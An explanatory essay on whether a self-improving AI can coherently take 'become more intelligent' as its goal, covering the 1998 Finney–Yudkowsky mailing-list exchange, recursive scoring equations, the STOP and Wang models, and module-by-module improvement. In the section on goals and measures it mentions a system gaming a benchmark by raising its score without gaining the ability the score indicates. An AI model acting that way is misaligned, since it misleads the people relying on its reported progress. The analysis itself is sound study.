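# Can a self-improving AI take intelligence as its goal? The circularity objection and the replies to it

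## What is circular about an AI whose goal is to become more intelligent?

The circularity objection concerns a self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) whose goal is to become more intelligent. The AI needs a way to tell whether a change has made it more intelligent. If the test of intelligence is skill at making itself more intelligent, the test relies on the notion it should explain, and the goal seems to give the AI nothing to aim at.

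Hal Finney, a software developer and cryptographer, raised the problem on 11 September 1998 in an email to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would extend human life and ability. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Finney 1998) discusses a scenario in which each machine designs a better successor. The scenario came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who later co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Finney asked, "But better at what?" He argued that the successor could not be better only at designing the next machine, "because otherwise the improvement is meaningless". He wrote that there had to be some grounding, some objective criterion that makes one design better than another.

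### The scenario behind the question

In fifteen selected posts from that month, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the "singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the hard-to-foresee changes that would follow. The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead straight to drastically superintelligent minds. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, and Finney's email followed four days later.

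In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition compares a machine with people but gives no rule for comparing two machines that have both surpassed people, and every later step of the explosion requires that comparison.

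What Yudkowsky calls a seed AI begins below human level and rises by redesigning itself. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, his notice for a later edition of his design document, describes it as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". How far it rises depends on a feedback loop. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) builds this loop from three quantities: intelligence, computing power, and efficiency, meaning how much intelligence the system gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI can optimize its own code better, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent on the same hardware.

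Suppose, as a toy model, that each unit of intelligence gained leads to efficiency improvements that add a further *k* units, where *k* is fixed. If *k* is one half, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the AI stalls two units above where it began. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains never die away. Yudkowsky called the point at which self-improvement starts to sustain itself the "Transcend Point". This calculation only makes sense if intelligence comes in amounts, and Finney was in effect asking what they would be amounts of.

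Plenty of self-improvement raises no such puzzle. Self-improvement, in the broad sense, is a system changing its own design, code or training so that it performs better by some standard. A compiler that rewrites itself to run faster has done this, and a stopwatch settles the matter. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which each improved version is also better at making the next improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, drew the line in a similar place, with slightly different words. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, summarise his scheme, it has three levels:

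- self-modification, where code changes without necessarily getting better, as in a virus that rewrites itself;
- "weak" recursive self-improvement, where a system optimizes its performance inside a fixed algorithmic framework and meets diminishing returns;
- "strong" recursive self-improvement, where the capability to improve itself improves.

The circularity objection concerns the strong kind, because only there does "better at improving" become part of what "better" means.

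Finney also quibbled with the word "self". He wrote that if each generation designs a machine with a substantially different architecture, the machines are producing a series of new individuals rather than improving themselves. This distinction affects what happens to the AI's goals, but the question "better at what?" needs an answer whether the AI rewrites itself or builds a replacement.

### Goals and measures

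The objection is aimed at an AI that has intelligence as a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake. (Yudkowsky called this a supergoal in his early writings.) A chess program might also try to become more intelligent, but as a subgoal, one it pursues only because it serves another goal. Its final goal is to win games, so a change to its code is an improvement if the program wins more games as a result.

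The content of a goal, meaning the state of the world that would fulfil it, is different from the way a system pursues it. For the chess program, the content is won games, and the pursuit is search, evaluation and whatever else the program does. An AI that pursues intelligence for its own sake seems circular because the content of its goal is the ability it uses to pursue goals.

A goal also differs from a measure, which is a reading taken to track progress. Most measures are proxies, quantities measured in place of the thing one wants. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, is a common proxy for ability. A system can game a measure by raising its score without gaining the ability that the score should indicate, like a student who has the answer sheet. So an AI could have a definite number to raise and still have no good answer to Finney.

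### Yudkowsky's earlier version

Yudkowsky had already run into this difficulty in his own work. On 7 September 1998, in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a long design document of the same name, about half complete. Three days later, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) mentioned that he had just added a section on "pattern-catchers", his term for neural networks and evolutionary programming. On 12 September, replying to Finney under the same subject line, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted a passage from the document and explained that it concerned pattern-catchers. He had very probably published the passage before Finney wrote.

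An evolutionary program generates candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the ones that score best, varies them and repeats. The candidates can themselves be evolutionary programs, so that the process produces better evolutionary programs. To find out which candidate is more efficient, someone has to run each of them on a problem from outside the process, such as sorting lists. Yudkowsky thought it would be "nicer and faster" to reward efficiency at self-enhancement directly. But he asked, "how do you actually measure it?", and concluded that this approach "leads to circular logic".

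So both men accepted that there was a problem of this kind, but they disagreed about which systems it affects. Yudkowsky held that it affects only systems that people train as a whole, and that a seed AI avoids it by improving one module at a time. A module is a part that can be changed and tested separately from the rest.

### The argument in steps

Neither Finney nor Yudkowsky laid the objection out formally. A version strong enough to threaten the whole idea of intelligence as a goal would go like this:

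1. To pursue improvement as a goal, a system needs a standard that ranks some possible changes above others.
2. An AI whose final goal is to become more intelligent has only the standard "more intelligent" to go by.
3. For an AI that improves itself recursively, "more intelligent" means "better at producing more intelligent systems".
4. So before the AI can rank two designs, it must rank the systems that those designs would produce, and for that it needs the same standard again.
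5. A standard that requires its own prior use at every step ranks nothing.
6. Therefore the goal "become more intelligent" gives the AI no standard of improvement, and the AI cannot pursue it.

Premise 1 is only that an agent choosing between two changes to itself needs some basis for the choice. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) overstates this when it says that improvement "is impossible without a way to measure the process". Taken literally, that is wrong, since a child can get better at arithmetic even if no one tests her.

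Premise 3 is far more contentious, and Finney did not assert it. He reasoned that if being better meant only being better at designing the next machine, improvement would be meaningless. Being better must therefore also involve something else, and he wanted to know what. He was asking for a grounded measure, a score that depends at some point on results other than the ability to produce better-scoring systems. The six-step argument adds the assumption that no such measure is available.

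The circularity objection also differs from the claim that self-improvement runs out. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traced interest in self-improving machines back to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which listed self-improvement among seven aspects of AI to study. After decades of programs that learned for a while and then stalled, critics called the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Finney made a similar claim in his email. He suggested that intelligence may be only search through a space of solutions, in which case difficulty grows exponentially and ten times the computing power yields only a modest gain in problem-solving. Both claims are about how far improvement can go, and both assume that one can tell how far it has gone. Anyone who says that a program stalled at a disappointingly low level already has a standard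 for judging that level, whereas the circularity objection is that no such standard exists.

### Three objections under one name

Joe Dees, another member of the list, replied to Finney within the hour. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Dees (1998) proposed that a better mind is one that builds more complete and more accurate models of the world and of the most efficient ways to influence it. This answers the question "better at what?" without circularity. But Dees then saw a problem with applying this standard, since nobody has a perfect model against which to check the candidates' models.

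His difficulty shows why it helps to separate the objection into parts. People use "circular" for at least three complaints, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

#### The standard is empty

This is the complaint in the six steps, and the only one of the three that involves a circle in the strict sense. Suppose the rule is that one machine is better than another when it builds better machines, and imagine an endless line of machines, each of which builds the next. Ranking each machine above its builder satisfies the rule, because the third machine ranks above the second, and what the third builds ranks above what the second builds. Ranking each machine below its builder, or ranking them all equal, also satisfies the rule, so the rule alone can't establish whether the machines are getting better or worse.

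In his email, Finney worried that a machine somewhere along the line might take up a hobby and direct its descendants' skills toward "the superhuman equivalent of inventing anagrams". He was concerned that goals might drift from one generation to the next, but his example also illustrates the circularity problem. If "better" means only "better at building better machines", it is hard to say what has gone wrong in that case. A series of machines that each build a better inventor of anagrams fits that definition as fully as a series that each build a better physicist.

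If this complaint is sound, "more intelligent" has no definite meaning here. Even a judge with unlimited evidence and computing power could not say which of two systems was more intelligent, because there would be no fact to find. A reply therefore has to give the term a meaning. It can point to a result outside the loop that makes some systems better than others, or it can reject premise 3 and deny that intelligence means skill at self-improvement.

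#### Nobody can apply the standard

Finney next asked how, even if "more intelligent" has a clear meaning, he could judge an intelligence greater than his own. He thought IQ tests would work for the early machines but not for later ones. He considered instead asking for a machine that could solve in a day the problems he could solve in a week. This would identify faster machines, but he thought more intelligent people also understand more deeply and have an intuitive grasp of problems that others cannot handle at all. A test made up of problems the examiner can already solve would not reveal those abilities.

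Three days later, in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, Bostrom (1998) described the same contrast as one between weak superintelligence, a human-like brain running at a higher speed, and strong superintelligence, which is also qualitatively superior. The judging problem concerns the strong kind, since a gain in speed can be measured with a stopwatch.

Turchin later described the problem from the AI's point of view. Once the AI passes human performance, it begins to solve problems that nobody has solved before. The difficulty of those problems is unclear, so solving them is weaker evidence of its ability, and the AI has no earlier results to compare itself with.

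The complaint does not identify a circularity. Someone who cannot read Russian cannot rank Russian poets, but that does not make Russian poetry ill-defined. If the complaint is sound, an AI could get better or worse without being able to tell, and it would lose the ability to recognize improvements around the point where its successors outgrew its tests. Besides the AI that Finney had in mind, the same problem would affect people overseeing a machine abler than themselves, and an AI that pursues intelligence only as a subgoal, if it relies on judging how intelligent its successor is. Replies to the complaint therefore need to address whether a weaker judge can verify the work of a stronger performer, and for which kinds of work.

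#### The standard does not choose

The last complaint is that there are too many good standards of intelligence, even if the AI can apply them. Finney's example was the Browns, a caste of aliens in the fiction of Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. He described them as "idiot savant engineers" who design and build things at lightning speed. They might do badly on an IQ test, but they would be ideal for designing new AIs with talents even more extreme than their own. An AI deciding what to build next could pursue specialized talents like theirs or more general abilities. Finney asked which mental skills it should keep and enhance, which the goal of becoming "more intelligent" does not determine.

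Turchin quotes Yampolskiy as saying that "No change is strictly an improvement", because a gain in some areas comes with a loss in others. In Turchin's example, one AI completes ten tasks out of ten at a difficulty of 100, while another completes nine out of ten at a difficulty of 110 and fails badly on the tenth. Turchin gives them the same average. (Scoring the failure as zero puts the second at 99, which is close enough for his purpose.) He would want the first AI to drive a car and the second to do research. The average is a good measure, but it hides the difference that a designer would care about most.

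The meaning of "intelligence" had already been shifting in the thread before Finney wrote. On 8 September Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, pointed out that by a six-year-old's definition, which counts everything a person knows and can do, people today are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. He added that much of that intelligence is in social organization. Researchers who try to measure individuals apart from their social supports are looking for something narrower, though Hanson noted that this has been rising as well. An AI told to raise its intelligence might do best to read a library if the six-year-old's sense is meant, but to work on its own code if the narrower sense is.

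If this complaint is sound, "become more intelligent" could mean many different goals, each of which may be definite and non-circular. The programmer or the AI then has to choose one, and that choice determines what kind of mind results far more than the word "intelligence" does. A reply could give a principled way of weighting abilities against each other, or evidence that the important ones rise together, so that the choice hardly matters. It could also use some other final goal to determine which abilities to improve. In Turchin's example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible has reason to improve the abilities that help it make them, but no reason to improve the ones it would need for writing verse.

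## When is "better at building better systems" a usable standard?

The strict form of the objection rests on premise 5, that a standard which requires its own prior use at every step ranks nothing. As a general claim this is false, because mathematicians often define things in terms of themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on definitions, Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth give exponentiation as an example where the circularity is "entirely on the surface". One clause sets *m*⁰ = 1, and the other, *m*ⁿ⁺¹ = *m*ⁿ · *m*, defines each later power using the one before it. Finding 2³ requires 2², which requires 2¹, which requires 2⁰. Since 2⁰ is 1, 2³ is 8.

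The first clause, known as the base clause, is essential. Without it, the second clause fits the series 1, 2, 4, 8, but also 5, 10, 20, 40 and a row of zeros. So whether "better at building better systems" can rank anything depends on whether it comes with something like a base clause.

### Adding a task score

Suppose that each design *x* has a task score *r*(*x*), which records how well it does on tasks other than building machines, and that it builds one successor, *s*(*x*). Its value *V* could then be

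*V*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *g* · *V*(*s*(*x*)),

where *g* is a discount between 0 and 1 that sets how much the successor's value counts. To work out the value of one design, one needs the value of the next, which is just what premise 5 condemns.

Suppose *g* = 0.5. X builds Y, Y builds Z, and Z builds copies of itself. Of these three, only Z can do any tasks. A rival, W, does tasks badly and also builds copies of itself.

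| Design | Builds | Task score *r* | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 0 | 5 |
| Y | Z | 0 | 10 |
| Z | Z | 10 | 20 |
| W | W | 2 | 4 |

Z's successor is another Z, so *V*(Z) = 10 + 0.5 · *V*(Z), and the only solution is 20. The first term is zero for Y, so *V*(Y) is half of 20, or 10, and *V*(X) is half of that, or 5. The same calculation as for Z gives *V*(W) = 4.

X therefore outranks W, although X cannot do a single task. Anyone interested in recursive self-improvement should want this result, since X leads within two generations to a machine that scores five times as high as W. A designer who looked only at task scores would keep W and discard X. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in practice, finding a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for self-improvement. The paper's system, as *Self Improvement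 via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it, chooses the next agent by the performance of a parent and all its descendants.

Scoring only the tasks would avoid self-reference. Yampolskiy describes a formal model by Mahoney that does this, in which a goal is a function that assigns a number to each output. Roughly, one program improves on another if its outputs eventually score higher. A program is recursively self-improving if, when asked for a successor, it returns the next member of an endless series of such improvements. This definition is not circular, but it gives no separate credit for skill at building successors, so X would not count as an improvement on W.

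A designer still has to choose *g* in the equation for *V*. With *g* = 0.4 instead of 0.5, X is worth about 2.7 and W about 3.3, which reverses their ranking. (The switch comes at about 0.447, the square root of one fifth.) Choosing *g* means deciding how long a wait for better machines is acceptable, and the idea of "better at building better systems" doesn't determine that.

Once *g* and the task scores are in place, though, there is only one sensible answer. Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns it into a sum:

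*V*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *g* · *r*(*s*(*x*)) + *g*² · *r*(*s*(*s*(*x*))) + …

*V* no longer appears on the right. If task scores have a ceiling and *g* is below 1, this sum is finite. No other set of values with a ceiling satisfies the equation. If two solutions differed at X, then with *g* = 0.5 the difference would double at each successor and eventually exceed any ceiling.

The ceiling matters most in the scenario Good and Yudkowsky had in mind. If task scores double with every generation and *g* is 0.5, the doubling cancels the discount, so each generation adds the same amount to the sum. Every machine in the line then has infinite value, and the sum can no longer rank them. Scoring machines by the percentage they get right on a fixed set of tasks caps the scores and prevents this, but it can't distinguish between machines that get everything right.

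### The same idea as a coin toss

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran into the circularity while building a program that asks a language model to improve other programs and then improves itself in the same way. They note in an appendix that it isn't obvious how to define performance at improving improvers without a cycle. They solve this by defining a program's merit as its average score over many plays of a game of chance. In each play, a coin lands heads with probability λ. On heads, the program gets an ordinary task, and its score on that task is the result. On tails, the program is asked to build a better version of itself, and the coin is tossed again for the new version.

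The definition works because the game always ends with an ordinary task, after 1/λ tosses on average. The definition has the same form as the equation for *V*, with *g* equal to 1 − λ and *r* equal to λ times the task score. With a fair coin, X in the invented example averages 2.5 and W averages 2. These are half their values in the table, so their ranking is unchanged.

Zelikman and colleagues' version adds another layer of self-reference. A program building its successor is given this same scoring rule to maximize, so the standard and what the program builds depend on each other. They argue that the rule is still well defined, just as a recursive computer program is.

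Zelikman and colleagues also warn that a program that returns itself when asked for something better may not be the best possible one. It "may equally well be a minimizer", because only the program that starts the process pushes scores up rather than down. The invented example has a mild version of this problem. Z and W both reproduce themselves exactly, but one is worth five times as much as the other, so finding nothing to improve in itself does not show that a system is good.

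### Taking the task score away

If every task score is zero and the rest of the example stays the same, Z's equation becomes *V*(Z) = 0.5 · *V*(Z), which only 0 satisfies. Y and X get their values from Z, so they are also worth 0. W is worth 0 too, so all four designs tie.

Removing the discount, so that *g* = 1, makes the problem worse, because the equation then requires only that each design has the same value as its successor. X, Y and Z must share a value, but that value can be any number, and so can W's. X can therefore rank above W, below it or level with it, and none of these rankings would be wrong.

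The circularity objection is correct about a standard like this, but it applies here only because premise 3 counts only skill at building successors as intelligence. If other abilities count even a little, premise 5 no longer applies, and pure builders like X can still get credit for what they lead to.

### Counting offspring

Each design so far has had exactly one successor. If designs can build several machines, a standard with no task score may rank them after all. Suppose, in another invented example, that each A builds one A and one B and then stops working, while each B builds six As and then stops. Let the value of a design be proportional to the total value of the machines it builds. Writing *a* and *b* for the two values and *k* for the constant of proportionality gives

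*k* · *a* = *a* + *b* and *k* · *b* = 6*a*.

Combining these gives *k*² − *k* − 6 = 0, so *k* is 3 or −2. The negative solution would make one of the two values negative, which leaves *k* = 3 and *b* = 2*a*, so a B is worth twice as much as an A. The equations fix only the ratio of the values, not their size, but the ratio is enough for a ranking.

Counting the machines confirms the result. The fifth generation descended from a single A has 188 machines, and the fifth descended from a single B has 408. The ratio of B's count to A's alternates above and below 2, getting closer to it each generation. The growth of both populations approaches a factor of three per generation, which is what the constant 3 measures.

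Population biologists use the same calculation. Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1930 as "reproductive value", the number of future offspring an animal of a given age can expect, with later births discounted at the population's growth rate. Biologists use it to work out how much the young and the old contribute to future numbers, and they don't treat it as a measure of an animal's intelligence.

Likewise, A might be an excellent physicist and B a stamping press, and B would still score twice as high on this standard. An AI that adopted it would have a definite, computable goal and good reason to turn itself into a factory.

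The example contains no task scores, and its ranking comes from the number of machines each design builds. If every design built just one machine, the numbers would all be the same and A and B would tie. The measure is therefore grounded in a result other than the ability to produce better-scoring systems, but that result is the wrong one. A grounded standard is not empty, but it takes a further argument to show that it measures intelligence.

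### When circularity is a defect

Philosophers have a more general account of which circular definitions work. On the traditional view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a definition must pass two tests. It must not let us prove anything new about other matters, since defining a word cannot reveal facts about the moon. It must also let us replace any sentence containing the new term with an equivalent one without it. The standard with a task score passes the second test because *V* does not appear on the right side of the sum given earlier.

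Some recursive definitions fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* gives the example of a recursive definition of truth for sentences of arithmetic, which has no such replacement within arithmetic.

Gupta and the logician Nuel Belnap went further in their book *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993) and defended definitions whose circularity nobody can remove. The encyclopedia entry illustrates their theory with a predicate, G. A thing is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. Socrates is therefore G, and Xenocrates, another philosopher, is not. If we assume that Plato is G, or that he is not, the definition confirms the assumption, but it contradicts whichever assumption we make about Aristotle.

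Gupta and Belnap treat such a definition as a rule for revising guesses. One starts with any guess about which things are G, applies the definition to get a new guess, and repeats. Whatever the first guess, every later one includes Socrates and excludes Xenocrates. Plato stays in or out, depending on the first guess, and Aristotle alternates between the two forever. So a definition whose circularity can't be removed can still settle some cases while leaving others unsettled.

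The same process can be applied to the invented designs. If we guess that X, Y, Z and W are all worth 0 and repeatedly apply the equation for *V* with *g* = 0.5, Z's value rises to 10, then 15, then 17.5, approaching 20. If we guess that they are all worth 100, Z's value falls to 60, then 40, then 30, also approaching 20. From either start, X ties with W in the fourth round and leads from the fifth onward. Reaching the exact values would take infinitely many rounds, but the order of X and W settles quickly and, like the verdict on Socrates, does not depend on the initial guess.

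With no task scores and no discount, the comparison between X and W is like Plato's case instead. Whatever values Z and W have in the initial guess stay the same through every revision. A case like Aristotle's is also possible. If a design counted as good exactly when its successor was bad, a design that copied itself would switch between good and bad at every revision.

Some circular definitions settle only some cases. Gupta (2006), in *Finite Circular Definitions*, constructs a definition over the real numbers that has uncountably many self-confirming answers. Any set confirms itself if it contains 0 and also contains *x* + 1 whenever it contains *x*. All these sets contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the definition settles those numbers, but it doesn't settle 0.5, which some of the sets contain and others don't. Other circular definitions settle every case. Suppose an object *a* is G if either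 *a* or *b* is G, and *b* is G if neither is. Every first guess then leads within two rounds to the answer that *a* alone is G.

For a self-improving AI, whether the standard is circular matters less than whether it settles the comparisons the AI has to make. Inspecting the standard may not reveal this. Gupta proves that no general method can tell, for every circular definition in the language of arithmetic, whether its revisions settle into a fixed answer or a repeating cycle within a finite number of rounds. But for the equation with a task score, the argument from a ceiling is enough to tell.

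Some philosophers reject the revision theory, but the reply to premise 5 doesn't depend on it. A standard with task scores and a discount is acceptable even on the traditional view. The revision theory also allows the definition of a standard that has neither, but that definition still gives no verdict on X and W.

### A search for a fixed target

The equation for *V* takes each design's successor as given. But a self-improving system has to use its standard to decide which of its attempted successors to keep, which makes the circularity tighter. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models this case.

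The model contains a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs, and a score for which lower is better. The system starts with one program, which generates a candidate. If the candidate has a lower score, it replaces the old program. Otherwise, the old program generates another candidate. Wang assumes that a program's chances of generating each candidate are fixed and do not depend on earlier steps, which makes the process a Markov chain. One program is the target, the best by some separate measure of usefulness. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target.

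The definition is circular because a program's score is the number of steps it takes to reach the target, but that number depends on which candidates the system keeps, and the system uses the scores to choose them. Wang requires a score to be consistent, meaning that whenever it ranks one program below another, the lower-ranked program takes longer to reach the target when the system uses that same score to choose candidates.

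Wang shows how to construct a consistent score by working outward from the target. The target scores 0, and every other program starts at infinity. The next step is to calculate how long each program still at infinity would take to reach the target if it could move only to programs with finite scores. The quickest program gets its time as its score, and the process repeats until every program has been scored. The method resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest routes on a map.

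The scoring works because no later score is lower than an earlier one. When a program joins the scored set, the remaining programs can move to it too. Each one's new expected time is a weighted average of its old expected time and the added program's score. Since the added program was the quickest of those left, this average can't be lower than that program's score, so no score needs correcting.

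Wang's example has four programs. The table gives each program's chances of generating each of the four, its score when *p*₁ is the target, and its score when *p*₄ is the target. The *p*₄ scores use the same method but are not in Wang's paper.

| Program | Chance of generating *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | Score if *p*₁ is the target | Score if *p*₄ is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 37.33 |
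| *p*₂ | 0.75, 0, 0.25, 0 | 1.33 | 8 |
| *p*₃ | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.67 | 4 |
| *p*₄ | 0, 0.58, 0, 0.42 | 3.06 | 0 |

With *p*₁ as the target, *p*₂ generates it with probability 3/4 and so needs 4/3 steps on average. At that stage *p*₃ would need 4 steps, because its only route is to generate *p*₁ directly, with probability 1/4. Once *p*₂ has a score, *p*₃ can also go through *p*₂, and its average falls to 8/3 steps. The program *p*₄ never generates the target itself and gets a finite score only because it often generates *p*₂, much as X got its value from Y.

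Changing the target to *p*₄ reverses the ranking. The programs and their abilities to generate one another are the same in both columns, so the programs can't be ranked by how well they lead to better programs until someone chooses a target. The system can use the score to reach that target efficiently, but the score gives no reason to pursue it.

Wang then tested the search's efficiency on randomly generated sets of 2 to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The first program in each set chose uniformly among all of them. Each of the others chose, with random weights, from a random subset of 10 to 100 programs. Over ten repeats at each size, the expected number of steps from the first program to the target grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. A straight line fitted this relation with an R² of 0.983,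 where 1 is a perfect fit. For the largest sets, blind guessing would take about a million attempts on average. Wang also ran the search 100 times on one set of that size, and it reached the target every time.

The simulation is good evidence that a consistent score can guide a search well, but weak evidence that real systems could improve themselves so quickly. Its programs are lists of probabilities and contain no code. Real programs don't come in a finite set with a known best member, and a real system could learn from its failed attempts, which the Markov assumption rules out.

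The time needed to compute the scores is a more serious problem. The simulations used scores computed in advance, and Wang acknowledges that computing them takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. A system with enough time to compute the scores could therefore check every program and would not need the search. Wang suggests instead giving each program a design task whose result can be evaluated and scoring the program on that result. Such a score could be biased, noisy or inconsistent, and Wang leaves open how the procedure would then behave.

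## Does improving one module at a time avoid the circle?

Wang's idea of scoring a program on a design task with a checkable result is close to Yudkowsky's 1998 reply to Finney, in which a seed AI reworks its own modules one by one instead of designing a complete successor. Yudkowsky thought designing a new generation from scratch would probably take at least as much intelligence as the original's human designers had, so an AI that starts below human level has to work on parts.

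A single module is easier to test than a whole mind. Yudkowsky suggested measuring a module's speed, search depth (how far ahead a program looks) and performance in "toy domains" (small artificial problems). A new chess module could play against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov the year before. The ability of the whole AI is then its skill at redesigning modules. Yudkowsky insisted that this was "Not circular", because that skill is ultimately measured by speed, search depth and games against Deep Blue.

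Suppose two AIs each rewrite the same chess module, and the first AI's version wins 60 games out of 100 against Deep Blue while the second's wins 40. The first AI is the better redesigner, at least of chess modules, and we can tell this without ranking the AIs' successors. In the equation for *V*, module tests like this would supply the task score *r*. So the reply answers the strict form of the objection, provided that scores for the parts add up to a sensible score for the whole.

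### Domdules

Yudkowsky called the parts "domdules", short for domain modules. In September 1999 he explained to another list member that a domdule contains codelets, small pieces of code that work on one domain. The domains are things like causality, similarity and reflexivity (the AI's thinking about itself), not bodies of knowledge about cars or the French Revolution. The AI's model of the world is just the related contents of all the domdules, viewed together.

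In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a module that would notice low-level features of code, then middle-level ones, then high-level ones, much as the visual cortex does with images. Yudkowsky credited the concept to the vision scientist David Marr, whose model of human vision gets from pixels to a three-dimensional scene through a series of layers, each extracting higher-level features than the last. The module would not turn goals into designs. One could test a module like this by giving it programs with known features and counting how many it finds.

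He made an exception for pattern-catchers such as neural networks, which do not separate easily into modules. Yudkowsky planned to use evolving processes inside a seed AI, for intuitions or for forming symbols, but not to mutate the AI as a whole. A pattern-catcher used this way would itself be one module, and the AI could test it on an outside problem without taking it apart.

### Parts of a system and parts of a goal

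In July 1999 Christopher Maloney, another member of the list, wondered whether everything people do is a "sub-problem" of advancing to the next level. Yudkowsky answered that this stretched the idea too far. He meant that a large problem breaks up into little ones that need different kinds of thinking, as a corporation divides into specialties, and he wasn't talking about subgoals.

Suppose an AI wants to halve the time its sorting routine takes. Its subgoals might be to find the slow loop, write a faster one and check that the output is still correct. Its modules might include one that analyses causes and one that combines design elements. The AI would use the causal module for all three subgoals, and would also use it if it were planning a bridge.

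A subgoal takes its standard from the goal above it. Finding the slow loop in a routine is progress only because making the routine faster is progress, and if the top goal has no content, neither do the subgoals under it. A module's test doesn't depend on the top goal. A search that looks eight moves ahead is deeper than one that looks six moves ahead, whatever the AI is for. Because of this independence, module tests can break the circle, but a module can also do better on its test while the whole system gets worse.

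### When a better module makes a worse system

Suppose an AI has two modules. A generator produces 10 ideas a second, of which 10% are right, and a checker tests 10 ideas a second and never makes a mistake. The AI therefore finds one right idea a second. An upgrade then raises the generator's output to 40 ideas a second, of which 4% are right. The generator's speed score has quadrupled, but the checker still tests only 10 ideas a second, so the AI now finds 0.4 right ideas a second instead of one.

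Replacing the crude speed test with a count of the right ideas the generator produces does not solve the problem. That count also rises, from 1 a second to 1.6, but most of the extra right ideas never reach the checker, and no test of the generator alone can reveal that.

| Generator | Checker | Right ideas produced per second | Right ideas found per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (10 a second, 10% right) | 10 a second | 1 | 1 |
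| New (40 a second, 4% right) | 10 a second | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Old | 40 a second | 1 | 1 |
| New | 40 a second | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Whether the new generator is an improvement depends on how fast the checker is. The two generators perform equally well when the checker handles 25 ideas a second, and the new one performs better if the checker is faster.

Yudkowsky's critics on the list noticed this weakness. Matt Gingell told him in September 1999 that coordination between modules was the fundamental issue, and that there was "a lot of hand waving" in what he had written about interfaces. Yudkowsky had written in December 1998 that he wasn't sure he could code anything useful without "reflexive glue", the places where the AI holds itself together. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes general intelligence as a supersystem of specialized processes that are "interdependent".

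The obvious remedy is to test the whole system after each change, and to keep the new generator only if the AI finds more right ideas. This can take a lot of computation if the system is large. *Optimas* (2025) offers a method that takes less, for AI systems built from several components. It gives each component a local score and trains that score to agree with the result of the whole system. It runs the system up to and including that component and samples two candidate outputs. It then estimates how well the whole system would do with each output by running the later components and averaging the final results, and trains the local score to rank the two outputs in the same order. As the components change, *Optimas* collects new comparisons and adapts the score, so a generator's score would reflect the current checker.

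I think of this as a good engineering answer, but it changes what the modular reply rests on.

 

If a module's score is its contribution to the whole system, and the system's score is its skill at redesigning modules, each score depends on the other and the definition is circular again. Giving the whole system a task score of its own, such as right ideas found per second, avoids this. *Optimas* has such a score because it starts from a task and a way of marking the result, but Yudkowsky's formula for the whole AI does not include one.

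### Getting out of dead ends

An AI that changes one module at a time, and keeps a change only if it then finds more right ideas, can miss an improvement that requires two changes. In the table, it would reject both the new generator, which cuts output to 0.4, and the faster checker, which leaves output at 1. It would therefore never combine them, though together they would raise output to 1.6.

Yudkowsky told Finney that AIs may go down a dead end "but they can always retrace their paths". A system that keeps copies of its earlier versions can undo a bad change. But in the example, undoing the new generator takes the AI back to one right idea a second, where the same rule rejects the same two changes again. To get past that point, the AI has to test changes in combination. With 100 modules and one proposed change to each, there are 100 single changes, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At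 a minute per test, the pairs take about three and a half days and the triples sixteen weeks.

Finney (1999), in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, raised the same problem after reading about Perry's program, which stalled after two or three rounds of improvement. People can easily see when a simple program is stuck on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. Finney doubted that anyone could see this in a system as intelligent as themselves. Yudkowsky replied that a system unable to notice a local optimum and think its way out probably couldn't understand its own design, and so would fail as a seed AI. That is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a system that meets it.

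Yudkowsky did not expect steady progress either. Four days before he wrote that the AIs "can't get *stuck*", he told Hanson to expect "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement coming only from human help or added computing power. The two statements are compatible if being stuck means being unable to go back and a bottleneck means being unable to find a way forward. But in that case, the ability to retrace its steps would not help an AI get past a bottleneck.

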